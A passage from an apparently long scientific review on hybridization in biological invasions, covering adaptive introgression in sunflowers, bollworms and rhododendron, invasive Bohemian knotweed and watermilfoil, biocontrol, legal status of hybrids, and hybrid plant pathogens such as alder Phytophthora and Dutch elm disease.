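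Currat and colleagues concluded that invaders' genes pose a limited threat to native gene pools. The cordgrass hybrids are an exception, but they don't fit the model's assumption that individuals of both species are equally good at passing on genes. Smooth cordgrass shed far more viable pollen than the native species.

### Telling selection from chance

Chance alone can fill an invader with local genes, so biologists need other evidence that a gene was useful. One sign is that the gene is far more common than the rest of the foreign DNA, as with the European segment on chromosome 11 in South American honeybees. This works only if most of the genome has stayed free of foreign DNA. If local genes have spread throughout the genome, as the model predicts for a long expansion, a useful one is hard to distinguish from its neighbours.

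The length of a foreign stretch of DNA also helps show whether selection spread it. Recombination cuts foreign DNA into shorter pieces each generation, so after *t* generations a piece averages roughly 100/*t* centimorgans. (One centimorgan is a stretch in which recombination occurs in about 1% of eggs or pollen grains.) A piece that is both long and common probably spread quickly because selection favored it. But long pieces also survive without selection in parts of the genome that hardly recombine.

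Evidence for selection is stronger when the same foreign gene spreads in several separate places, because chance should seldom produce that pattern. By chance, genes should move mainly from an established native population into a newcomer. The three fast-moving genes in California's salamanders went from the newcomer into the native population, which strengthens the case that selection spread them. The most direct evidence comes from growing carriers and non-carriers together in the field, although this measures the gene's value today and not during its original spread.

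### The Texas sunflower

The common sunflower, *Helianthus annuus*, grows across much of North America. In central and southern Texas it flowers earlier and has smaller flower heads and purple, mottled stems, which make it resemble a local species, the cucumberleaf sunflower (*H. debilis*). In 1951 the botanist Charles Heiser proposed that the common sunflower was able to spread there because it took up genes from *H. debilis*. He later named the Texas form *H. annuus texanus*, and it became one of the best-known plant examples of adaptive introgression.

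Early genetic work supported his view. "*Helianthus annuus* ssp *texanus* has chloroplast DNA" reported *H. debilis* markers in 13 of 14 Texas populations and in none of 14 populations outside the range of *H. debilis*.

Field experiments then suggested that the *H. debilis* genes might help the plants resist insects. Whitney, Randell and Rieseberg grew the Texas form and ordinary common sunflowers in two gardens for *Adaptive introgression of herbivore resistance traits in the weedy sunflower Helianthus annuus* (2006). The Texas form produced 55% more seed on average. It also differed from ordinary sunflowers on three of seven measures of insect damage, each time in the direction of the more resistant *H. debilis*. The researchers then recreated the supposed ancestral cross by backcrossing hybrids to the common sunflower. Among these plants, selection at one or both sites favoured those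 that resisted seed midges and seed-eating caterpillars as *H. debilis* does. *QTL mapping identifies candidate alleles involved in adaptive introgression and range expansion* (2014) searched for the *H. debilis* genes responsible and found three regions of the genome where the *H. debilis* version was associated with higher fitness.

Mitchell, Owens and colleagues (2019), in *Hybridization speeds adaptive evolution in an eight-year field experiment*, let such hybrids evolve. In 2003 they planted 500 backcross plants, each about a quarter *H. debilis*, at each of two sites in central Texas. At one site they also planted 500 common sunflowers from north Texas as controls. They tilled the plots every winter, pulled up wild sunflowers within 250 metres and stored seed from each generation. In 2017 they grew several generations side by side.

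The controls' seed output had not changed. The hybrids had started out worse than the controls, but by the eighth generation, hybrids from the shared site made over 50% more seed than the controls (51% in the paper's abstract, 56% in its text). Hybrids from the other site made 14% more, but the difference was not significant.

Pollen from wild Texas sunflowers complicates the result. By the sixth or seventh generation, every hybrid plant tested carried some outside DNA, which made up about 5% of the total. The researchers couldn't measure outside DNA in the controls. The hybrids may therefore have improved partly by taking up genes from locally adapted neighbours. This would also be adaptive introgression, but from a different donor.

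Mitchell, Luu and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid evolution repeats itself across environmental contexts in Texas sunflowers (Helianthus)*, added a third site near Houston with both hybrids and controls. Again only the hybrids gained fitness. Their traits also changed much as they had at the first site (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.08 for the controls). All the hybrids descended from a single first-generation plant and a single pollen donor, so selection had the same few gene versions to act on at every site. Even so, these experiments are good evidence that *H. debilis* genes can help common sunflowers adapt to Texas.

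The wild Texas form, however, doesn't seem to have those genes. Owens and colleagues compared whole genomes from 109 wild Texas plants with those of common sunflowers elsewhere and of several related species. Common ancestry should give common sunflowers inside and outside Texas the same number of variants shared with *H. debilis*, and interbreeding with it should give the Texas plants more. Most of the Texas plants had fewer. Only one of the 109 had clear *H. debilis* ancestry, which made up about 2% of its genome and was probably recent.

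That test could miss a small *H. debilis* contribution in Texas, because common sunflowers outside Texas have exchanged genes with *H. petiolaris*, a close relative of *H. debilis*. But a method that fits all the species' relationships at once should not have this problem, and its best estimate of the contribution was zero.

Owens and colleagues also showed how the early markers could have misled people. They randomly picked 30 common sunflowers from outside Texas and listed every DNA position where all 30 differed from *H. debilis*. At 36% of these positions, more than 1% of the gene copies in Texas plants were still the *H. debilis* type. With reference samples as small as those of 1990, a marker can look unique to one species when it is just uncommon in the other.

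The Texas form probably adapted using variation already present in the common sunflower. Its distinctive traits all fall within the range found elsewhere in the species. The largest genetic differences lie in blocks of DNA that hardly recombine, mostly inverted stretches of chromosome, and some of these blocks are associated with temperature.

Some Texas sunflowers also carry DNA from another local species, the silverleaf sunflower (*H. argophyllus*), amounting to as much as 20% of the genome in coastal populations. This DNA is most common in parts of the genome where recombination is frequent, which suggests, as with African ancestry in honeybees, that selection is removing much of it. There is no evidence that it helped these sunflowers spread.

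### Bollworms in Brazil

The cotton bollworm, *Helicoverpa armigera*, is a moth whose caterpillars attack cotton, soybean and many other crops. It comes from the Old World, and researchers first reported it in Brazil in 2013. A close relative, the corn earworm (*H. zea*), already lived there, and the two species interbreed.

Valencia-Montoya and colleagues (2020) compared moth genomes from 2013 and 2017. The 2013 invaders carried a good deal of *H. zea* DNA, as Currat and colleagues' model would predict for an expanding population. By 2017 they carried less of it, in shorter pieces. Recombination alone would shorten the pieces without reducing the total, so selection was probably removing *H. zea* genes from the invader. New arrivals of unmixed bollworms could have had a similar effect.

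One region of the genome moved the other way, from the invading bollworm into the native earworm. It contains *CYP337B3*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down pyrethroid insecticides, and it became more common in the earworm between 2013 and 2017. This is a convincing case of adaptive introgression because the gene has a known function, farmers' spraying selects for it, and little of the rest of the earworm's genome came from the bollworm. But the transfer benefited the native pest. The bollworm already had the gene, so hybridization can't explain the bollworm's spread through Brazil.

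### Rhododendron in Britain and Ireland

*Rhododendron ponticum* is an evergreen shrub native to Spain, Portugal and the Black Sea region. Gardeners brought it to Britain in 1763, and it now invades woods, heaths and bogs. Most British and Irish plants descend from Iberian stock, yet they do well in cold parts of Scotland. A popular explanation is that they got their cold tolerance from *R. catawbiense*, a hardy species from the Appalachian Mountains that British growers crossed with *R. ponticum*.

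The idea rests on a genetic survey by the botanists Richard Milne and Richard Abbott. They tested 260 samples from across the British Isles and found *R. catawbiense* DNA in 27 and DNA from another American species, *R. maximum*, in two. The *R. catawbiense* DNA was especially common in eastern Scotland. Selection by cold could explain this, but so could Scottish landowners buying the hardiest garden hybrids. About nine in ten samples showed no American DNA, so the shrub evidently didn't need it to invade most of the country.

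Erfmeier, Tsaliki and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic and phenotypic differentiation between invasive and native Rhododendron (Ericaceae) taxa*, tested the idea in Ireland. They collected material from six populations each of Irish, Spanish and Georgian *R. ponticum* and of the two American species. In 478 genetic markers from 120 plants, the Irish and Spanish plants were completely intermixed and the American species were separate. Irish plants had four markers shared only with one or other American species, but Spanish plants, which had no history of crossing with those species, also had four such markers.

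Erfmeier and colleagues also froze pieces of leaf and measured how fast the damaged cells leaked.

| Plants | Temperature at which leakage reached half its maximum |
|---|---|
| *R. catawbiense*, North America | −36.9°C |
| *R. maximum*, North America | −31.4°C |
| *R. ponticum*, Georgia | −24.0°C |
| *R. ponticum*, Spain | −16.3°C |
| *R. ponticum*, Ireland | −14.3°C |

The Irish plants were the least hardy, the opposite of what American cold-tolerance genes should produce. The temperatures are approximate, because the team tested one plant per population and had kept the plants in a greenhouse over winter, with only a week in the cold before the test.

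Resemblance in the growth experiments was not enough to infer a cross. Irish seeds germinated about as well as those of *R. catawbiense*, and Irish seedlings divided their growth between shoots and roots much as both American species did. With no sign of American genes in the Irish plants, Erfmeier and colleagues concluded that these similarities had evolved independently.

None of this settles the question for Scotland, because southern Ireland's mild winters gave cold tolerance little reason to evolve there, and Milne and Abbott had found no American DNA in their 29 Irish samples either. The obvious test is to compare the frost hardiness of eastern Scottish plants with and without *R. catawbiense* DNA, as Erfmeier and colleagues called for in 2011. Even if the plants with that DNA were hardier, this would not be a case of an invader taking up a local gene, since both species are foreign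 to Britain and probably met in gardens and nurseries.

### How often has anyone shown it?

For a single gene, as for a whole hybrid, ancestry is easier to show than performance or cause. Biologists have documented many local genes entering invaders, but Currat and colleagues' model shows why a gene's presence alone is little evidence that it is useful. Evidence of benefit is much scarcer. The sunflower experiments provide it only for genes that the wild plants turned out to lack, and the bollworm study only for a gene that passed to the native species. Whether local genes benefit the rhododendron is still a guess.

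Neither these cases nor the honeybee's chromosome 11 shows that an invader would have spread less without a local gene. Testing this would require breeding otherwise similar invaders with and without the gene and comparing how well they establish at the edge of the range. Adaptive introgression is well supported in evolution generally, but its role in causing invasions is still mostly inferred.

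## Bohemian knotweed and hybrids that escape control

Bohemian knotweed is one of the few invasive hybrids that researchers have grown beside both its parents. It is a cross between Japanese knotweed and giant knotweed, two tall perennials from East Asia. People brought both to Europe in the 19th century, and later to North America, as garden and forage plants. All three form dense stands, especially along rivers, and crowd out most native plants.

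*Rapid phenotypic differentiation in the iconic Japanese knotweed s.l. invading novel habitats* (2024) reports that Bohemian knotweed's parent species usually grow in different places in Japan and rarely hybridize there. European gardeners grew both, and the hybrid was in English gardens by 1872.

### One female clone

Apart from a rare dwarf variety, all the Japanese knotweed that geneticists have tested in Europe belongs to a single clone. The clone is female, and *New insights into the phylogenetic relationships of Japanese knotweed* (2023) notes that it produces seed only by hybridizing with related plants. The species also includes plants that make pollen, but none of the common variety seem to have reached Europe.

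The clone spreads through its rhizomes. *Asexual spread versus sexual reproduction and evolution in Japanese Knotweed s.l* (Bailey, Bímová and Mandák, 2008) reports that a piece one centimetre long can grow into a new plant. Floods and people moving soil carry these pieces to new places.

The clone dominates partly because gardeners planted it widely before it became a notorious weed. It also tolerates many conditions, and in the Czech Republic it has invaded more kinds of habitat than giant knotweed or the hybrid. *General‐purpose genotypes and evolution of higher plasticity in clonality underlie knotweed invasion* (2025) attributes its success to genotypes that suit many environments and to the evolution of more flexible clonal growth. A plant with almost no genetic variation can therefore become a major invader without hybridizing.

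### How giant knotweed restores seed and variety

Giant knotweed provides the pollen that Europe's Japanese knotweed clone lacks. The clone has 88 chromosomes, in eight sets of 11, and giant knotweed usually has 44, in four sets. An egg with 44 chromosomes and a pollen grain with 22 produce a hybrid with 66, two-thirds of them from Japanese knotweed. Hollingsworth (1998) used chloroplast DNA to show that Japanese knotweed was the mother of all its hybrids.

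The hybrids are partly or fully fertile, so they can breed with one another and with their parent species. The original cross has also happened several times in different places, so Bohemian knotweed is the most genetically varied of the three. *Assessing the genetic composition of invasive knotweeds* (2024) refers to at least four genetic types of hybrid. Bailey and colleagues suggest that repeated backcrossing to Japanese knotweed could recreate the pollen-producing form that Europe lacks.

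Most of the seed on Japanese knotweed in Britain is produced by pollen from Russian vine, a garden climber. Bailey and colleagues grew 37 seedlings from 11 sites in England and Wales, and all had the 54 chromosomes expected from that cross, 44 from the knotweed and 10 from the vine. These hybrids rarely establish in the wild. Seed was uncommon in Britain until the 1970s, and the researchers suggest that warmer autumns, more visits from honeybees and more planting of Russian vine have since made it common.

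Seedlings of any parentage seem to contribute little to the spread of knotweed in Britain and the Czech Republic. Bailey and colleagues grew seedlings from wild seed and found many different chromosome numbers, but established wild plants nearly always have 44, 66 or 88 chromosomes. Most of the seedlings grew well in cultivation, so the problem may be that seeds rot during mild, damp winters. Parts of North America may suit seedlings better, and botanists have found knotweed reproducing by seed in Massachusetts. The hybrid made up 42% of the 92 knotweed populations in one survey across the United States, and in the west it outnumbers Japanese knotweed by about five to one.

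### How cloning preserves a hybrid

Sexual reproduction quickly breaks up a successful hybrid's combination of genes. At Dolgellau in Wales, Bailey and colleagues grew eight seedlings from a female Bohemian knotweed with 66 chromosomes. The seedlings had between about 74 and 94 chromosomes. A piece of rhizome from the same plant would have grown into a genetically identical plant.

A single successful cross can therefore spread along a river without losing its hybrid vigor. Occasional seedlings provide new genetic combinations, and any that do well can then spread as clones.

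### Does the hybrid outgrow its parents?

In *Hybridization increases invasive knotweed success* (2014), Parepa, Fischer and colleagues tested 50 clones collected between southern Switzerland and northern Germany: 27 of Bohemian knotweed, 13 of Japanese and 10 of giant. They had grown all the clones in one garden for several years to reduce any lasting effects of their original sites. They then planted ten rhizome pieces from each clone, one per pot, with seedlings of five native species in every pot. A year later they weighed the growth above ground.

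On average, the hybrids weighed almost three times as much as the parents, which did not differ from each other. The hybrids also suppressed the native plants more. About two-thirds of the rhizome pieces sprouted, at similar rates for all three kinds of knotweed, so the hybrids' advantage came from how they grew afterwards.

Parepa and colleagues also tested whether the hybrids were poisoning neighbouring plants. They added activated carbon, which absorbs many plant toxins, to half the pots. If knotweed toxins had been holding back the native plants, the carbon should have helped them. Instead, the native plants grew less with carbon, and more of the knotweed sprouted.

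This is good evidence that established hybrid clones outperform both parents under these conditions, but weaker evidence about hybridization in general, because the researchers sampled hybrids that had already succeeded in the wild and would have missed any that died out. The 13 Japanese knotweed clones were also genetically identical, so the experiment compared many hybrid genotypes with only one from that parent. Those identical plants still grew differently, possibly because of methylation or other lasting changes in gene activity.

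Herpigny, Dassonville and colleagues (2011) found no such advantage in Belgium. In *Variation of growth and functional traits of invasive knotweeds*, they report that the three knotweeds grew at similar rates in places where they occurred together. Giant knotweed, the least invasive of the three in Belgium, differed mainly in its shape and leaf arrangement. The two results are compatible if hybrids have an advantage when small fragments compete with other plants but lose it once stands are established. The Belgian hybrids may also have been different from the clones that did best in the pot experiment.

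Regrowth depends partly on the clone. Pyšek, Brock and colleagues (2003), in *Vegetative regeneration in invasive Reynoutria (Polygonaceae) taxa*, laid ten rhizome pieces from each of 15 Czech genotypes on soil and counted how many had sprouted after 30 days. Nine of the genotypes were hybrids, five were giant knotweed and one was Japanese knotweed. The table compares their results with those of an earlier Czech experiment that Bailey and colleagues describe. The earlier experiment also included stem pieces and several planting conditions.

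| Plant | Sprouted, earlier experiment | Sprouted, Pyšek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bohemian knotweed | 61% | 64% |
| Japanese knotweed | 39% | 80% |
| Giant knotweed | 21% | 68% |

The hybrid ranked first in one experiment and last in the other. Pyšek and colleagues found no significant difference in regrowth between hybrids and giant knotweed, but rates for individual hybrid clones ranged from 30% to 100%. A researcher who tested only three clones could therefore conclude that hybrids regrow better or worse than their parents, depending on which clones were chosen. Clones with an even mixture of the parents' genetic markers tended to sprout best, although with only nine hybrids this could have been chance.

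How well a clone regrew in pots did not predict how common it was in the landscape. The most widespread hybrid clone grew at 24 of the sites sampled, and 60% of its pieces sprouted. Another clone grew at only one site, although 90% of its pieces sprouted. Age and transport may explain much of the difference, since a clone that people planted a century ago has had longer to spread than one that arrived recently.

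Other field evidence does favour the hybrid. Parepa and colleagues cite Czech records in which it spread faster than its parents, and Bailey and colleagues report that it outcompetes them where they grow together. The evidence that Bohemian knotweed outperforms both parents is therefore stronger than it is for most invasive hybrids. But Japanese knotweed was already a severe invader, so the cross worsened an existing invasion rather than starting one.

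### Herbicides and hybrid watermilfoil

Hybrids can also be harder to kill. In Czech trials that Bailey and colleagues summarize, digging up the rhizomes almost controlled giant knotweed, and digging combined with the herbicide glyphosate controlled Japanese knotweed. No treatment controlled the hybrid. *Low genetic variation of invasive Fallopia spp* (2017) warns that seedlings could add genotypes that tolerate herbicides or biological control even better.

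The best experiments on how hybrids respond to herbicides concern watermilfoils, water plants that spread from broken stems. Eurasian watermilfoil is a widespread invader in North America, where it has crossed repeatedly with the native northern watermilfoil. Lake managers noticed that some suspected hybrids survived treatment with 2,4-D, the herbicide they use most against the plant.

LaRue, Zuellig and colleagues (2012), in *Hybrid watermilfoil lineages are more invasive and less sensitive*, tested this with plants from Michigan and Wisconsin. They cut 12-centimetre tips from hybrids and Eurasian watermilfoil, soaked them for two days in water or the herbicide 2,4-D, then planted them and measured their growth about three weeks later. The first experiment used 244 plants from ten populations, and the second used 176 plants from 15 others.

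The hybrids grew longer than Eurasian watermilfoil even without herbicide, so the researchers also measured sensitivity by dividing each treated plant's growth by the average growth of untreated plants from the same population. By this measure, too, the hybrids did significantly better at every dose except the lowest, 0.1 milligrams per litre. The hybrids came from at least five genetic groups, probably the products of separate crosses, so the result was not due to one tolerant clone spreading from lake to lake.

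All the plants at a given dose shared one tub, which LaRue and colleagues acknowledged as a weakness. But each tub held both hybrids and Eurasian plants, so differences between tubs can't easily explain why the hybrids did better. A more serious limitation is that the researchers left out northern watermilfoil, the native parent, so they could not tell whether the hybrids were more tolerant than both parents or had inherited their tolerance from that parent.

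High doses of the herbicide could still kill the hybrids. In a preliminary test, doses above 2 milligrams per litre killed both kinds of plant. Managers usually aim for 1 to 2 milligrams per litre, while the highest dose in the main experiments was 0.5. The lower doses are still realistic, because herbicide applied to one part of a lake quickly drifts and dilutes. Plants at the edge of the treated area can survive and recolonize it.

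LaRue and colleagues also surveyed 16 lakes. Managers had treated half of them with 2,4-D at least twice in ten years, and hybrids were more common in those lakes. Treatment may have killed parent plants more readily than hybrids, but managers may also have been more likely to treat lakes where hybrids grew densely, or boats may have spread hybrids to the same busy lakes that managers treated. Sampling the same lakes before and after treatment would help distinguish these explanations.

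Hybrid ancestry only roughly predicts how a particular plant will respond to herbicide. In both experiments, populations of the same kind differed significantly in how well they grew after treatment. In tests of another herbicide, fluridone, a hybrid strain in Townline Lake, Michigan, was less sensitive than both other hybrids and Eurasian watermilfoil. Managers therefore need to know which clone is in the lake and how it responds to the herbicide.

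The label "hybrid" can also mislead managers of variable-leaf watermilfoil. *Hybridization, cryptic diversity, and invasiveness in introduced variable-leaf watermilfoil* reports that hybrids are larger than one pure lineage but not another, so managers who treated only hybrids would miss pure-lineage plants that can be just as troublesome.

### Insects that specialize on one host

Classical biological control means importing a natural enemy from an invader's home range. Regulators prefer specialists, because an insect that eats only one or a few plants is less likely to attack crops or native species. But specialization can also make the insect less effective against hybrids. It may not recognize a hybrid as food, or it may lay eggs on one where its young can't survive. Even if most hybrids in a varied population are suitable hosts, there may be a few that the insect can't control.

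The knotweed psyllid, *Aphalara itadori*, is a small sap-sucking insect from Japan. Biologists have mainly used two populations. They recommend the one from Kyushu, in the south, against Japanese and Bohemian knotweed, while the one from Hokkaido, in the north, develops best on giant knotweed.

*Could hybridization increase the establishment success of the biological control agent* (2024) reports that Hokkaido psyllids laid more eggs on Bohemian knotweed than on Japanese knotweed, but few of the young survived to adulthood. The researchers also crossed the two psyllid populations, hoping to produce an insect that would establish more easily. The second-generation offspring laid no more eggs than the parent populations. On each knotweed, their survival was either intermediate between the parent populations or better than at least one of them.

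Biologists began releasing psyllids in the field in Britain in 2010, in Canada in 2014, and in the United States and the Netherlands in 2020. They have released more than 200,000 in Canada alone. The insects have survived winters and laid many eggs in spring, but their populations have generally died out within two generations and have never become dense enough to control the weed.

Hybridization is probably not the main reason for this failure, since the psyllid has also failed to control Japanese knotweed. Predators seem to be a larger obstacle. In one experiment, populations of the Kyushu psyllid persisted only inside closed sleeves that kept predators out. Poor-quality foliage and an unsuitable climate may also contribute.

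At least one insect does better on Bohemian knotweed than on Japanese knotweed. Lee, Endriss and Blossey (2026), in *Species Identity Drives Geographic Variation in Leaf Traits and Palatability*, fed leaves from 29 Japanese and 17 Bohemian knotweeds to beet armyworms, caterpillars that eat many kinds of plant. Those fed Bohemian knotweed were more likely to survive to the pupal stage and reached it about five days sooner. The hybrid's leaves were also less tough. An insect that specializes in knotweed might respond differently, but these results give no reason to think that hybridization made knotweed generally unpalatable.

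Recent psyllid releases have had limited success. In North Carolina, the state agriculture department (NCDA&CS) found second-generation psyllids at most release sites, but the following year it found psyllids at only one. The department suggests late frosts may kill the young shoots the insects need. Pennsylvania made its first release in the summer of 2025. Penn State Extension's *Biological control of knotweed* reports that psyllids survive better when people cut or spray the knotweed first, because it then produces tender regrowth.

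In June 2026 the US Department of Agriculture authorized permits for releasing a third population of the psyllid, from Murakami in Japan. The Federal Register notice (2026) lists Bohemian knotweed and both its parent species as targets. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues still described attempts to establish the psyllid in North America as unsuccessful.

Specialist insects can severely damage hybrids, as they have with saltcedars. These Eurasian shrubs line many rivers in the western United States, where much of the invasion consists of hybrids between *Tamarix ramosissima* and *T. chinensis*. Leaf beetles that biologists began releasing in 2001 readily eat the hybrids and have stripped large stands of their leaves. Plants with more *T. ramosissima* ancestry suffer more beetle damage but put more of their growth into roots, which helps them recover.

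The beetles' success against saltcedar threatened the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird that nests in the plant. The Department of Agriculture ended its beetle releases in 2010 because of this risk. Removing hybrid cordgrass from San Francisco Bay similarly threatened native rails that had come to depend on it.

### Hybrids in invasive-species law

Laws on invasive species often list plants and animals by name, which can leave the status of a hybrid unclear. In England and Wales, anyone who "plants or otherwise causes to grow in the wild" a plant listed in Part II of Schedule 9 to the Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 commits an offence. The original list included Japanese knotweed but not the hybrid. In 2010 the government added giant knotweed and a separate entry for hybrid knotweed, defined as *Fallopia japonica* × *Fallopia sachalinensis*.

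This entry clearly covers a first-generation cross between the two species. It presumably also covers a backcross, which descends from both, but it doesn't mention later generations. Bailey and colleagues note that botanists can distinguish Bohemian knotweed from its parents by its leaves and the hairs on their undersides, but need to count chromosomes or measure DNA content to recognize a backcross. The cross between Japanese knotweed and Russian vine has no entry of its own.

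The European Union's Regulation 1143/2014 relies on a list of species, but its definition of an alien species includes "any hybrids, varieties or breeds that might survive and subsequently reproduce". A viable hybrid of a listed species can therefore fall under the rules without its own entry on the list. The definition doesn't require reproduction by seed, so it should also cover sterile hybrids that spread from fragments. It is less clear how the rules would apply to a mostly native plant with a little introduced ancestry, because the definition sets no minimum share.

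Naming a hybrid separately removes some of this doubt. EPPO's *Isoenzyme diversity in Reynoutria taxa* (2005) records that Bohemian knotweed was on EPPO's list of invasive plants alongside both of its parents. EPPO is an intergovernmental plant-protection organization, and its lists are recommendations rather than laws.

In the United States, the regulation of hybrids varies by rule and by state. Federal restrictions on importing certain large constrictor snakes explicitly include their hybrids. Washington State lists Bohemian knotweed as a noxious weed, separately from Japanese and giant knotweed.

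### How much foreign ancestry can a protected species have?

Conservation officials have the opposite problem of deciding when a native population has absorbed too many foreign genes to qualify for protection. The US Endangered Species Act defines "species" to include "any subspecies of fish or wildlife or plants" and distinct populations of vertebrates, but the definition doesn't mention hybrids. The two federal agencies that administer the act proposed a policy on hybrids in 1996 but never adopted it, so they still decide case by case.

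The westslope cutthroat trout shows how hard it is to set a limit on hybrid ancestry. In 2003 the US Fish and Wildlife Service decided that fish that looked like the native trout could count as westslope cutthroat even if up to 20% of their genes came from other trout. But in the Montana stream described earlier, fish with 20% rainbow trout ancestry had only about half as many offspring as pure cutthroat trout.

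A stricter limit would deny protection to populations that still carry most of the native genome, some of which may be the last in their rivers, while a looser one could protect fish that spread rainbow trout genes into streams where the cutthroat trout are still pure. The right limit may therefore depend on whether any pure populations remain nearby, which a single percentage doesn't reflect.

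## Plant diseases that arose from hybrid pathogens

The microbes that cause plant diseases often travel on their hosts unseen by inspectors, and hybrids between these microbes cause several serious diseases. Most of these microbes are fungi or water moulds. Water moulds, or oomycetes, grow as branching threads and live much as fungi do, but the two groups are only distantly related. The best-known water moulds belong to the genus *Phytophthora*, which includes the cause of the Irish potato famine.

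### How related pathogens meet and combine

When two related species share a region and their hybrids do badly, selection favours individuals that don't cross, and barriers to mating build up. Species that evolved on different continents never faced this pressure. *Molecular Characterization of Natural Hybrids* cites a comparison of two brown seaweeds that have been in contact for between 100 and 10,000 years, depending on the place. They hybridized less where they had been in contact longer.

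The trade in live plants brings previously separated pathogens together, often in nurseries, where plants from many sources stand close together and may share water. *Phytophthora ×stagnum nothosp. nov., a New Hybrid from Irrigation Reservoirs* (Yang, Richardson and Hong, 2014) describes a hybrid often found in the reservoirs of several nurseries in eastern Virginia. *Evidence of a Natural Hybrid Oomycete Isolated from Ornamental Nursery Stock* (Benavent-Celma, McLaggan and colleagues, 2023) reports another from a survey of ornamental plants in 2014 and 2015.

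Pathogens can hybridize by mating, as plants and animals do, but some fungi can also hybridize without it. In parasexual recombination, the threads of two individuals fuse and a nucleus from one joins a nucleus from the other. The combined nucleus then loses chromosomes over successive cell divisions until it has a single set drawn from both individuals. Rust fungi can hybridize more simply, by exchanging whole nuclei when two strains fuse. For most of a rust's life, each cell has two separate nuclei, each with one set of chromosomes. After an exchange, the offspring has one nucleus from each parent strain, with the chromosomes in both unchanged.

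### Alder decline

In 1993, observers in the United Kingdom noticed a new disease of alders, the trees that line many European rivers. Infected trees have thin crowns and bleeding sores at the base of the trunk, and many die. The disease soon appeared across much of Europe, and was first recorded in Spain in 2009 and in Portugal in 2016, according to *Breeding Alnus species for resistance to Phytophthora disease in the Iberian Peninsula*.

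The main cause of the alder disease is a hybrid water mould, *Phytophthora × alni*, but biologists have changed their minds about its parents. *Stopping the Rot* (2004) describes how British scientists originally traced it to *P. cambivora* and an unknown relative of *P. fragariae*. Neither *P. cambivora* nor *P. fragariae* attacks alder, so the cross seemed to have produced a pathogen with a new host. In *Evidence for homoploid speciation in Phytophthora alni supports taxonomic reclassification*, Husson, Aguayo and colleagues instead identify the parents as *P. uniformis*, which has two sets of chromosomes, and *P. × multiformis*, which has four and is probably a hybrid itself. *P. × alni* has three sets, half of each parent's total, and did not undergo the chromosome doubling that produced common cordgrass.

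The revised parentage undermines the idea that the hybrid jumped to a new host, because alder was already a host of both parents. *Phytophthora, Nothophytophthora and Halophytophthora diversity in rivers, streams and riparian alder ecosystems* reports that the hybrid and both revised parents were found in diseased alder bark in Austria. The hybrid may nevertheless cause more severe disease in alder than its parents do.

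In that survey, 11.6% of the 824 alders in 17 riverside woods were dead, and another 36% had thin crowns or sores on the trunk. The hybrid probably did not cause all of this damage. The Austrian woods contained nine kinds of *Phytophthora*, and *Phytophthora Species Involved in Alnus glutinosa Decline in Portugal* reports more than 30 in declining alder stands across Europe and North America.

In *Genetic diversity and origins of the homoploid type hybrid Phytophthora ×alni*, Aguayo, Halkett and colleagues (2016) compared 269 samples of the hybrid with 110 of its parents to find out how it arose and spread. One genotype made up 80% of the hybrid samples. It must have arisen from more than one cross, because some of its samples had mitochondrial DNA from *P. uniformis* and others had it from *P. × multiformis*. These separate crosses happened to produce the same combination of nuclear markers.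 Across all the hybrid samples, Aguayo and colleagues counted at least 13 crosses.

They also found that *P. uniformis* is much less varied in Europe than in North America, which suggests that people brought it across the Atlantic. Trade probably helped spread the hybrid too. *An Overview of Phytophthora Species on Woody Plants* notes that the disease has appeared far from water, in orchard shelter belts and new woodland, so the trees may have been infected before they left the nursery.

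It is less clear whether the common genotype is becoming more dominant. In Aguayo and colleagues' samples, it was scarce in the late 1990s and dominant after 2000, which could reflect either selection or chance. Mizeriene, Cerny and colleagues (2020), in *Patterns of Genetic Diversification in the Invasive Hybrid Plant Pathogen*, found the opposite trend in 158 samples from seven countries. The genotype made up 55% of the samples overall, but its share was lower where the disease had been present longer. This is weak evidence for a decline, because they compared countries instead of following the same rivers over time, and sampling methods differed between countries. They also found 19 new genotypes, but all of them looked like older ones that had lost a few gene versions, so the apparent growth in diversity was mostly genetic loss.

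Both parent species are rare in most of Europe, and Aguayo and colleagues think the hybrid has replaced them under most conditions. Cold places may be an exception, because *P. uniformis* tolerates frost, while the hybrid survives poorly in alder bark during Czech winters. Mizeriene and colleagues had more Swedish samples of *P. uniformis* than of the hybrid.

### Dutch elm disease

The fungus behind the second pandemic of Dutch elm disease took genes from the fungus behind the first, though it didn't begin as a hybrid of it. *Ophiostoma ulmi*, a relatively weak pathogen of European elms, caused the first pandemic, which started in western Europe around 1910 and later reached North America. In the 1940s a more aggressive species, *O. novo-ulmi*, began to spread across the same regions, and it eventually killed most mature elms in Europe and North America. *O. ulmi* is now nearly extinct on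 both continents, according to *Complexities underlying the breeding and deployment of Dutch elm disease resistant elms*.

Both fungi spend part of their lives in the bark of diseased elms, around the breeding tunnels of the beetles that carry them, and they mated there. *Enhanced Outcrossing, Directional Selection and Transgressive Segregation Drive Evolution of Novel Phenotypes* (Brasier, Franceschini and colleagues, 2021) describes what the newcomer gained by mating. It had spread through Europe as a few clones, nearly all of the same mating type, so they could hardly reproduce sexually. Members of a clone also fuse their threads freely, which let debilitating viruses pass between them.

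Within a few years, *O. novo-ulmi* acquired the missing mating type from *O. ulmi*, along with new versions of the genes that control which individuals can fuse. The first hybrids between the two species were unfit and short-lived, but they survived long enough to pass on these genes. The clones diversified into many types that rarely fused with each other, and virus infections declined.

This is a better example of an invader using a resident's genes than the sunflower or the rhododendron, because biologists know what the genes do. Other regions offer a rough comparison. In New Zealand, where *O. novo-ulmi* arrived without the viruses and *O. ulmi* was absent, it remained largely clonal. In North America, where viruses are less of a problem, two clones still make up about 60% of one subspecies' population. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the viruses, since New Zealand also had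 no *O. ulmi* to donate genes and American elms are more susceptible. The genes may have helped to sustain the pandemic in Europe, but they did not start it, because *O. novo-ulmi* was already aggressive and spreading before it acquired them.

A second round of hybridization began in the 1970s, when two subspecies of *O. novo-ulmi* met in Europe, one spreading from the east and the other imported from North America. Brasier and colleagues sampled two of the places where the subspecies overlapped, Limburg in the Netherlands and Orvieto in Italy. *MAT-1* is the mating type that came from *O. ulmi*.

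| Years | Hybrids, Limburg | *MAT-1*, Limburg | Hybrids, Orvieto | *MAT-1*, Orvieto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1980 | 4.5% | 4.5% | about 0% | 0% |
| 1983–1986 | over 79% | 35% | over 72% | 11% |
| 2008 | about 100% | 43% | about 100% | 28% |

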